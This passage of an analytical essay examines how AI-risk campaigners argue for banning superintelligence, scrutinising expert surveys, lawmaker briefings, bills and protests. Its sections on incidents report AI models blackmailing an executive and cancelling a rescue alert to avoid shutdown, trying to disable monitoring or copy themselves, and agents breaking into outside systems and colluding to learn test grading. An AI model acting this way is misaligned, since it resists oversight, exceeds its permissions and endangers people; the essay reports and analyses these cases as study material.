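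The two reports give different definitions of what would be banned. KQED describes an AI that autonomously designs and builds its own successor. No company has such an AI yet, so banning it would not stop any current work. Pho describes AI systems that design, train or refine themselves, which could include much of what Anthropic already does. A workable law would need a definition somewhere between the two, perhaps one that requires people to understand and approve each important decision in building a new model.

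Anthropic says that full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control, and it wants companies to be ready for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their own successors. This is what you would expect from a well-meaning company in a race if PauseAI's account is right. Leahy would presumably reply that a company that believed this would be campaigning for the slowdown full time. The protesters also have a practical argument for acting before self-improvement is complete, because by then there might be very little time left to agree on anything.

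### If someone solves control

In all of these arguments, the race is dangerous because the winner can't control what it builds. If somebody solved that problem, ControlAI's line would no longer be true, because the winner would gain an enormous prize.

Of the three groups, only PauseAI discusses this possibility at any length on the pages compared here. It imagines a superintelligence that does exactly what its operator wants. The operator could use it to invent new weapons, hack every computer, overthrow governments and manipulate the public. PauseAI thinks the result might be a utopia or "an Orwellian nightmare", and asks whether anyone should trust a single person or company with so much power. This is why PauseAI demands democratic control as well as proof of safety.

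This argument differs from the one about extinction, since a dictator needs people to rule. But it matters for policy, because a pause that ended as soon as someone solved alignment would restart the race for a bigger prize. The danger could also arise before superintelligence. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, AI makes companies hundreds of times more productive while humans stay in charge. The Decoder reports that even there, Anthropic warns of authoritarian surveillance and manipulation tailored to each person.

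The scientist Michael Nielsen goes further in *ASI existential risk* (2025), arguing that the basic issue is the power superintelligence would confer on whoever or whatever held it, not whether it can be controlled. He builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis, under which there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of such a "recipe for ruin" today, but a superintelligence that sped up all of science might find one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or never discovered.

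Nielsen's main example is a doomsday cult that asks an AI to design a deadly virus. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the 1990s, had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Some members were trying to bring about the apocalypse. An aligned AI would refuse to help, but Nielsen doubts that every AI would stay aligned in this sense. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that retraining a freely available model to be far more helpful for such purposes cost only a few hundred dollars. Armies and intelligence agencies will also want systems that don't refuse.

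He adds that alignment research can make matters worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as a safety technique, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become a hugely successful product, which helped start the present race. In his view, such work makes AI easier to sell but doesn't help the world cope with what AI might discover.

Activists could use part of this. Nielsen observes that many people dismiss the whole risk because they can't believe a machine would escape human control. A campaigner who has only the rogue AI story has nothing more to say to them, but Nielsen's argument starts by assuming that the machine obeys.

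It also strengthens PauseAI's earlier claim that one rogue AI is enough. That claim was weak partly because variants of the same model tend to share the same faults. People who own AIs are more independent of one another, so even a small chance of catastrophe from each owner could add up to a large one.

Nielsen is less convincing when he says that control is not fundamental. The better institutions he hopes for would have to govern how people use superintelligence, and rules for users accomplish little if users can't control the machine. Control is therefore necessary, even if it isn't sufficient. He partly concedes this when he compares alignment to arm strength, which an Olympic swimmer needs but shouldn't pursue at the expense of everything else. He also uses "existential risk" for disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people and leave the rest alive, so his examples are stronger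 evidence for a risk of catastrophe than for a risk of extinction.

One reply is that defenders would have superintelligence too, and could use it to detect outbreaks or design vaccines. Nielsen expects this to hold for most problems in the short run, since people have usually dealt with the harms of new technologies as they appeared. But he worries that institutions will adapt too slowly when AI capabilities jump, and that some attacks may be much easier than any defence against them. Nobody yet knows whether he is right about the balance between attack and defence, and he admits that the whole debate still rests on toy models.

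Reducing the risk Nielsen fears also increases the one PauseAI fears, and vice versa. If only a few organisations have superintelligence, a cult is less likely to get hold of it, but those few have the power that PauseAI doesn't want anyone to have. If many people have it, nobody can easily become a dictator, but somebody is more likely to use it to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen would rather strengthen governments, laws and defences outside the AI companies than add to the companies' power, though he says he wishes he knew what to do instead of alignment research.

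## Expert warnings and incidents in place of technical steps

Arguments about races, training and control take time to explain, and a campaigner often has half an hour with a lawmaker who has used AI mainly for help with speeches. Campaigners therefore usually name experts who believe the conclusion instead of explaining the reasoning behind it. Since 2024, they have also been able to cite things AI systems have done.

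### Two ways to open a meeting

In her guide for campaigners, posted on 27 May 2025, García Martínez compares two ways to open a conversation with a lawmaker. The first is the bare claim "AI poses an extinction risk." The lawmaker will probably ask "How so?", and the campaigner then has to prove it. García Martínez thinks a policy advisor at a campaign group lacks the authority to do that alone. Talk of an AI escaping its makers also sounds abrupt to someone who hasn't heard how these systems work.

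The second opening uses the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence from 2023 that calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. García Martínez reads it out and hands over the list of signatories. She explains who the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers scan the page, and some remark that even Bill Gates is on it. Some are uneasy that the people building AI signed it too. She tells them that she felt the same and wondered what was driving the concern, and only then explains how developers make AI.

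The second opening works partly because its claim can be checked during the meeting. Lawmakers can see who signed the statement, whereas nobody in the room can check a forecast that AI poses an extinction risk. A lawmaker who wants to dismiss the warning has to explain why so many eminent people are mistaken.

In García Martínez's version, the names give the lawmaker a reason to listen to the explanation but don't replace it. She even keeps a little of the theory about goals. She says that to scheme against its developers, an AI need only work out that their plan isn't the best way to achieve its own long-term goals. It wouldn't have to be conscious or evil, though some people assume so.

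The statement commits its signatories to very little. The Center for AI Safety kept it short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Someone could sign it whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 90%. It doesn't explain why AI might kill everyone, and it contains no call to stop building it. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed, and their companies kept developing AI. The signatures are good evidence that many experts take the risk seriously, but not that they support the prohibition ControlAI wants.

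### Half an hour in Washington

The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* is easy to mistake for a ControlAI document, because it credits a list of lessons to "Leticia / ControlAI" and refers lawmakers to ControlAI for a further briefing. But Alon Torres made it, for meetings with congressional offices. Torres (2026), in *Congressional Briefing Printouts*, dates his materials to April and credits resources from both ControlAI and PauseAI. He plans the meeting like this:

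| Minutes | Subject |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | Thanks and introductions |
| 2–7 | Who is worried, with the list of signatories |
| 7–14 | Key concepts: "grown, not built", the race to superintelligence, the lack of safety guarantees |
| 14–22 | Solutions: public support, other countries, past treaties |
| 22–30 | Questions and the request |

The plan allows seven minutes for three concepts, or a little over two minutes each. That is enough to state the premises about opacity, competition and control, but the plan leaves out the reasons an AI would seek power. Torres also prepares answers to eleven objections, but not to the question of why an AI would kill everyone, which one reader of *The Compendium* kept hearing from his family.

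He cites the experts again in several of his answers. To "Sounds like science fiction", he replies that the people building AI are the ones warning about it, and that nuclear fission went from the laboratory to Hiroshima in under seven years. Both points are true. A lawmaker learns from them that the worried people are serious and that strange technologies can arrive quickly, but not how AI would kill anyone.

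### Where PauseAI's 14% comes from

PauseAI opens its page on extinction risk by saying that AI researchers "on average" see a 14% chance that superintelligent AI will lead to "very bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". The figure and most of the phrase match AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group, contacted about 4,271 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and gave the last an average of 14%.

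PauseAI's version misquotes the survey's "extremely bad" as "very bad". It also refers to superintelligence, while the survey question was about machines that outdo every worker, which need not be vastly more intelligent than people. The typical respondent saw a 60% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would follow within thirty years. If only those later machines could cause an extremely bad outcome, the overall 14% would imply a risk of roughly 23% once they existed. PauseAI may therefore have understated the risk these researchers would assign to superintelligence, though nobody asked them for that estimate.

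The choice of average matters more. The median answer was 5%, and a quarter of respondents answered 0%. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 12, 30 and 75%. Their median is 5% and their mean is 14%, but the mean would be about 7% without the most worried researcher. "On average" is correct, but it can lead readers to think a typical researcher believes 14%. The mean is still the right choice for someone who trusts all ten equally and can't tell who is right.

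The survey is also out of date. Grace, Stewart and colleagues repeated it in autumn 2023 with 2,778 researchers and a wider range of publications, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They also asked directly about extinction, wording the question differently for different groups.

| What researchers estimated | 2022 mean | 2023 mean | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|
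| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 14% | 9% | 5% |
| Chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same at any time, because humans can't control AI | 20.5% | 19.4% | 10% |

PauseAI was still using the 14% figure in February 2026, two years after the newer result for that question came out. It could have kept the figure by citing the estimate for the next 100 years, but it would have had to change the description.

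The 2023 means are inconsistent. Extinction or permanent disempowerment got 16.2%, while extremely bad outcomes, a broader category that includes both, got only 9%. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the figure for the worst one. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that wording has large effects, and cite research in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The medians vary much less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey on the ground that every direct question about extinction got a median of 5% or 10%.

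That addresses the concern about wording, but not the concern about who took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited in 2023. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who already fear doom. Only 15% of those invited took the survey, which Grace and colleagues point out is normal for one this large. But if sceptics skipped the survey more often than worried researchers did, the results overstate the field's concern.

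Researchers still treat the 2023 survey as the standard measure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) uses its answers as the human benchmark. The paper reports putting one of the same questions to 241 language models from 33 developers. These models learn from text that includes this debate, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

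Newer surveys cover other questions. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) reports that respondents saw a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe within five years, but a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, would count as a catastrophe. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. This is consistent with a median estimate of 5% for extinction, because a researcher can think extinction is that likely and still worry more about misinformation, which she thinks is almost certain.

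### "Even the floor is 10%"

Torres's cheat sheet answers the objection that experts disagree by saying that they disagree about how large the risk is, from 10 to 50%, but not about whether there is one: "Even the floor is 10%." Both limits are wrong. Depending on the question, between 49% and 62% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave a figure below 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates by well-known individuals that range from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy.

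Ten per cent is close to the lowest figure among famous people who have warned about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 10–20% for Hinton, 10–25% for Amodei and 10% for Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Torres seems to have mistaken the range among worried experts for the range among all experts.

His handout, the *AI Safety Briefing*, similarly attributes an estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of "civilizational catastrophe" to Amodei on the first page but to "the CEOs building these systems" on the last.

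Surveys can lead to the same mistake, depending on who is asked. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk polled people due to attend, and the median probability they gave for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed, told them to read memos by central figures in the group, and then polled them. The result is a fair summary of that group's views but little evidence of what experts in general think.

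Torres could have made a true claim that was nearly as strong. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of surveyed AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A lawmaker who looks up the "floor" will soon find LeCun, and may then distrust the rest of the briefing.

### Would you board the plane?

PauseAI and Torres both compare their risk estimates to the odds of a plane crash. PauseAI asks who would join a test flight that engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing, and Torres offers the line "If there's a 10% chance the airplane crashes, you don't fly." By September 2026, the comparison had reached the mainstream press. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety giving them similar odds for the next generation of aircraft.

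The comparison still works with the corrected numbers, because nobody would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing either. Even 0.01% would be far too high, since airlines make something like 100,000 flights a day and about ten would crash daily. Campaigners therefore gain nothing by claiming that 10% is the minimum.

The comparison is also weak because an aircraft engineer's estimate would come from calculations and test flights, whereas Axios notes that 10% in an AI laboratory can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty". Still, people would also have good reason to avoid a plane if its engineers had no idea whether it would crash.

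It also leaves out what people might gain. In the 2022 survey, the same researchers gave "extremely good" outcomes an average probability of 24%. Surgery might be a closer comparison. A dying patient may accept a 14% chance of death on the operating table, but someone who wants cosmetic surgery should not. Even a sick patient may be wise to wait if a safer operation might become available, so this comparison suits PauseAI's temporary halt better than StopAI's permanent ban.

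Nobody can opt out of the risk from AI the way a nervous passenger can decline to fly. That makes the risk harder to justify, since most people never agreed to it. It also means that one company can't end the risk by refusing to build AI, so the campaigner still has to explain the race between AI companies.

AI researchers themselves have not all favoured slowing down. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have moved between the two surveys, but they asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

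### When to trust the experts

A lawmaker who can't check a technical argument is right to give weight to people who can, as patients do with doctors. This works best when the experts have studied the question, mostly agree, and have often been right before. AI researchers know the technology, but they disagree enormously about extinction and have no record of predicting it. Their record of predicting AI progress is poor. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026, according to Retraction Watch, OpenAI posted manuscripts by one unreleased model with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems.

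Not all AI experts have studied the argument. In another survey, 78% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the argument makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to learn it.

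Citing an expert's estimate can also leave out the reasons behind it, which a campaigner would do better to give. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, backed him. Axios reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Hubinger is also the first author of the 2019 paper that defined inner alignment, so a campaigner who cites his estimate and MIRI's argument as separate evidence may be counting much of the same reasoning twice.

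*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they are estimates of different things.

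Lawmakers sometimes tell García Martínez that company heads are trying to attract investment by exaggerating what AI can do. She calls this a fair concern, but replies that scientists with no company to promote make the same claims about AI, and that Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. She adds that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. These are good replies because they concern people who lose by speaking.

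Torres adds that companies seeking investment would play down the risks, since "extinction risk" isn't a sales pitch. This argument is less convincing, because an investor may well want to own part of a technology that could overpower humanity if the danger seems far enough off. Hubinger spoke while Anthropic was preparing to offer shares to the public, and Axios found that many people took his post for either a blunder or fear marketing. Coxon had already written, "This is not a marketing stunt", in posts quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and said that many executives tone down their public language to sound sensible. He had just given up his job, so he is more believable on this point than a chief executive would be.

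Concern inside the companies also extends well beyond a few people who quit. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a "real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow progress. Signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, but many of them presumably own shares that would lose value in a slowdown.

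All of this concerns whether to believe the speaker, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it wants to sell something. A campaigner who can explain why a superintelligence would be dangerous can tell a sceptical lawmaker to ignore the chief executives. Without that explanation, the campaigner has only the list of names and has to defend the signatories' motives.

### Blackmail in the laboratory

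Incidents don't depend on anyone's motives in the way expert warnings do. According to ControlAI, AI systems that face shutdown in "testing scenarios" already "lie, blackmail, and even attempt to kill". The claim fits Anthropic's June 2025 study of "agentic misalignment".

Anthropic's researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. From the messages, a model could learn that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would bring help.

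The researchers built these situations to leave the models few other options. They placed the threat and the secret close together, which may have hinted at what to do, and they called the server-room test extremely contrived. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use. Yet the models weren't simply playing along with an obvious test. In one variation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it stated the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it stated the situation was a test.

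ControlAI's sentence is accurate because it includes the words "testing scenarios", but a reader won't guess how much the researchers had arranged. ControlAI also claims that no one at the AI companies knows how to stop this behaviour. That is now too strong, since Anthropic largely trained the blackmail out of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the training didn't remove misbehaviour in very different situations.

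García Martínez recommends an older example. In December 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave six models a goal, in some tests told them to pursue it at all costs, and let them discover that their developers had other plans. Five of the six schemed in at least one test, for instance by trying to switch off a monitoring system or copy themselves to another computer. This was early evidence that a language model could reason its way from a goal to deceiving its developers. Companies have long since replaced those models, and the tests revealed little about which goals training produces, because the researchers had supplied the goal.

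Torres's April 2026 handout has a page of newer cases, some from outside the laboratory. According to the *AI Safety Briefing*, a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 incidents of AI acting deceptively or covertly in more than 180,000 transcripts, and a fivefold increase in six months. That is fewer than four incidents per thousand transcripts, and part of the increase may reflect wider use, but nobody had set up these situations to test the AI.

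### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, the independent evaluator METR published a brief investigation, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

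In September, Anthropic published "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", which describes four similar cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that Meta's agents also intruded on an outside company.

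The Hugging Face case modestly supports instrumental convergence. The agents took access that nobody had given them because it would help them achieve another goal. Omohundro predicted similar behavior in 2008, when he argued that a chess robot would steal resources to play better chess. The case also supports the premise about training. OpenAI presumably wanted its agents to do the task, but they put great effort into finding out how it would grade them. This resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3.

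The incident also bears on the dispute over AI coups. One critic of *The Compendium* had argued that copies of an AI would have to organise and avoid detection, as human plotters must. In this case, hundreds of agents organised themselves without permission, but about 500 others on the message board didn't take part, so the copies did not all act together.

The Claude cases are weaker evidence of bad goals. Testers had asked the models to break into computers, and their main fault was ignoring signs that the computers belonged to real people. A human security tester who did that would be dangerously careless but not necessarily disloyal. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests deceptive alignment or an attempt to avoid shutdown.

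None of these incidents shows that an AI could defeat humanity, or that a first failure would be final. The companies survived, investigated and changed their procedures. Altman says in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the Hugging Face attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it made OpenAI pause training. People who expect clumsy and survivable warnings hoped events would go this way.

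### Whether incidents can replace the theory

The break-ins have made it much easier for campaigners to show that an AI can do serious things its developers didn't want, because they don't have to explain mesa-optimizers first. When García Martínez was giving her briefings, one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. By September 2026, lawmakers were raising the danger themselves. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and wrote of "AI models going rogue".

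But Hawley mainly complained that OpenAI had been "reckless", and a company can address that with better isolation and faster reporting. If a campaigner relies on the break-ins, the obvious reply is that developers should keep test systems off the internet. The campaigner needs the premises about power and the lack of a second try to explain why that might not be enough for a superintelligence, and the idea of inner alignment to explain why better-trained agents might not behave better.

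The theory also makes the incidents more persuasive. Any complicated technology fails in unexpected ways, and readers can't tell from a list of failures alone which kind will get worse as the technology improves. The break-ins matter more because researchers had predicted years earlier that goal-seeking systems would take resources and access that nobody had offered them.

A case built on incidents also weakens if the incidents stop. After a year without any, a lawmaker who knows only about the break-ins will reasonably conclude that the companies have fixed the problem. They may have, but deceptively aligned systems that had learned to recognise tests would also produce a year without incidents.

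## What the shorter argument achieved

More than 120 British lawmakers had endorsed ControlAI's campaign before the break-ins of summer 2026 gave campaigners an easier story to tell. The group had begun contacting them in late 2024, mostly with unsolicited emails.

### Counting the signatures

By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 lawmakers. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were peers, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. At least 23 of the lawmakers she met, or one in three, publicly supported the campaign. At the start, she had heard that no lawmaker would ever put their name to such strong wording.

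The number of supporters passed 100 in the second week of December, according to *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025). The following March, ControlAI's founder, posting as Andrea (2026), put the number at more than 110 and said that about half the British lawmakers ControlAI briefed went on to support the call. He also said ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, but that figure includes other countries, so it can't be used to calculate the share of briefed British lawmakers who signed.

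All these figures come from ControlAI. The closest thing to an outside assessment is a post by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They count 125 supporters by 5 May 2026 and call the campaign one of the fastest and most efficient in recent British politics. But their data also came from ControlAI, and they belong to Torchbearer Community, which ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this conflict of interest and say that ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft.

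The reported success rate of about 48.5% counts only politicians who didn't already support the cause before a meeting, and leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting began. ControlAI held more than 160 meetings. If each was with one new lawmaker, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, so about 47 of the 125 signatures probably came in other ways. The rate also excludes everyone who ignored the emails, and lawmakers who accept a briefing on AI risk are presumably more open to the subject than those who don't.

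The rise from one in three to nearly one in two could mean that the pitch improved, or that some lawmakers took months to sign. A lawmaker briefed in April 2025 who signed in October would count as a signatory only in the later figure.

lgonza and the co-author also say that ControlAI has signed up about 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That seems too high. It implies a total of about 1,400, which is roughly the number of MPs and peers, but 32 of the 125 supporters sat in the devolved legislatures. With the 279 members of those bodies included, the share is about 7.4%.

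Their comparison with eight other campaigns depends on whom one counts. ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. Counting only MPs gives a less flattering picture:

| Campaign | What it wanted | MPs signed | Time taken | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
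| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI had a harder start than the other campaigns. Polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had well over 100 staff and asked MPs only to sign a motion. ControlAI had about three people working on the British parliament, no contacts there and a subject that few MPs had thought about. Its progress was impressive for a group that size, though not exceptionally fast.

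### What the lawmakers signed

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The second praises specialised AI and then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

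Strictly speaking, signatories say only that eminent people have warned that AI might kill everyone. The statement doesn't explain why superintelligence would be dangerous, and it doesn't ask for a ban. lgonza and the co-author read it generously when they describe it as "recognising AI extinction risk".

Some supporters went further when they spoke. In the two Lords debates of January 2026, Baroness Foster, Lord Clement-Jones and Lord Goldsmith, who all signed the statement, repeated the premise about opacity. Lord Fairfax, who also signed, spoke of companies developing superintelligence "in competition with each other", and feared there might be only about five years in which to act (Hansard). In the second debate, one speaker made an argument from precedent that is not in the statement. The speaker said Parliament could act as early on superintelligence as the Warnock committee had on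 embryo research, when it proposed a 14-day limit on experiments long before scientists could keep human embryos alive for that long (Hansard).

These lawmakers had therefore learned some of the argument's premises as well as its conclusion and a list of names. But they mostly repeated the premises that rule out remedies, rather than those that explain why an AI would have a bad goal or act against people.

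### A bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI's supporters have also proposed laws. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel and others tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, and ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it could put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it. Even if all eleven had signed the campaign statement, they would make up only about a quarter of the MPs who signed, though some of the others may never have been asked to co-sponsor the amendment.

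On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development of superintelligence in Britain, restrict work that leads towards it, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The bill would also require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

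The bill is very unlikely to become law. It is a private member's bill, a kind that rarely passes without government support, and the government said the same day that a ban wasn't the "right approach". Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government was still considering narrower measures on national security. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that members often introduce such bills mainly to draw attention to an issue. Sobel, who called in a PoliticsHome article for AI safety to be part of Britain's G20 presidency the following year, seems to have had a similar aim.

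The bill covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or disable the authorities. This definition is based on a system's capabilities rather than its goals, which is sensible because no court could establish an AI's goals when its own developers can't. A lawmaker can therefore support the bill without any view on orthogonality or inner alignment, provided he believes that nobody could control such a system.

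Sobel's speech made a similar argument. He told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". He said such an AI could improve and copy itself, resist being shut down and seize critical infrastructure. The passages that Out-Law quotes don't explain why it would do these things. An opponent could ask him to explain, and the short answer about sub-goals on PauseAI's web page would have been a good reply.

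### From two protesters to a march

PauseAI's British chapter has grown too, mostly in turnout at protests. Its first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. PauseAI (2026), which organised a march with other groups on 28 February 2026, counted more than 300 people walking past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. On 21 November a larger crowd walked from the BBC to Downing Street, and one placard called AI the stupidest way to die (Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*).

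Nobody seems to have counted that crowd carefully. If Mills is right that it was around 1,000, turnout had doubled about every five months since February. If "hundreds" meant 500, it had doubled in about a year. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group claims that its protests double every seven months and imagines a march of a million people that pushes the prime minister into negotiating a global pause. At that rate, a crowd of 1,000 would take nearly six years to reach a million, but some marchers expect superintelligence within a year or two.

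Three marchers gave Anadolu Agency their reasons. Alastair, 60, expected an explosion in intelligence and a loss of control, and said nobody would win the "mad race". Josh, 24, said that an AI smarter than all humans could endanger everyone, but didn't explain how. Chris, 33, worried that an AI without human values might wipe people out while trying to gain more power and do whatever it thought it had been programmed to do. He was describing misalignment and the pursuit of power as a sub-goal, the parts of the full argument missing from Sobel's quoted remarks. At least one marcher could therefore say why an AI might do harm, though three people picked by a reporter can't represent a crowd.

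Marches and briefings serve different purposes, so a crowd of 1,000 isn't directly comparable with 125 signatures. Each group also does some of the other's kind of work. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced perhaps five to ten of the signatures. The MP who opened a Commons debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI for helping him prepare (Parallel Parliament (2025)).

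Extinction Rebellion, an environmental group, led hundreds more people to Downing Street on 5 December in a separate march against AI, but their complaints included the energy use of data centres. Turnout at AI protests therefore does not always measure belief in extinction risk.

### How much the wording mattered

ControlAI's campaign had several advantages besides a well-phrased argument, and persistence was probably one of the largest. García Martínez kept writing to lawmakers who hadn't replied, because a busy office may answer only the message at the top of the inbox. Nobody got angry, and some thanked her. She tried to end each meeting by asking for an introduction to a colleague.

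The 45-minute briefings also let lawmakers ask basic questions about a subject they would never have researched on their own. An MP usually has three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have none. Several lawmakers said technology firms often lobbied them about the benefits of AI, and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

ControlAI's request was modest. For a Labour MP, the statement mostly asked the government to do what it had already promised. ControlAI could also show lawmakers a YouGov poll in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 79% wanted an AI regulator. Signing became easier as the list grew, since the hundredth supporter could point to a former minister for AI who had already signed. If ControlAI had used the same argument to seek support for prison sentences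 for developers, it would probably have collected fewer signatures.

The roughly 47 signatures not counted in the success rate are also a reason for doubt. Some of these lawmakers were sympathetic before they met anyone from ControlAI, and others signed after only an email, so the briefing and its memorable lines can't have persuaded them.

The 125 signatures all came before July, so the 2026 incidents can't explain them. The incidents explain PauseAI's growth much better. Tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September, after the reports of rogue agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. In *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), Joseph Miller, who runs the British chapter, says, "Suddenly the message clicks." PauseAI had been making much the same case for three years, so it was the news that had changed. But people could respond quickly because somebody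 had already put the case into a form they could follow.

ControlAI could measure the effect of its wording by randomly assigning pitches to lawmakers. García Martínez already keeps about 80% of her pitch fixed and experiments with the rest, but she reports no success rates for each version. Even a randomized trial would be fairly imprecise. With 160 lawmakers in two equal groups and about half of them signing, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 15 percentage points.

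### Experiments on persuasion

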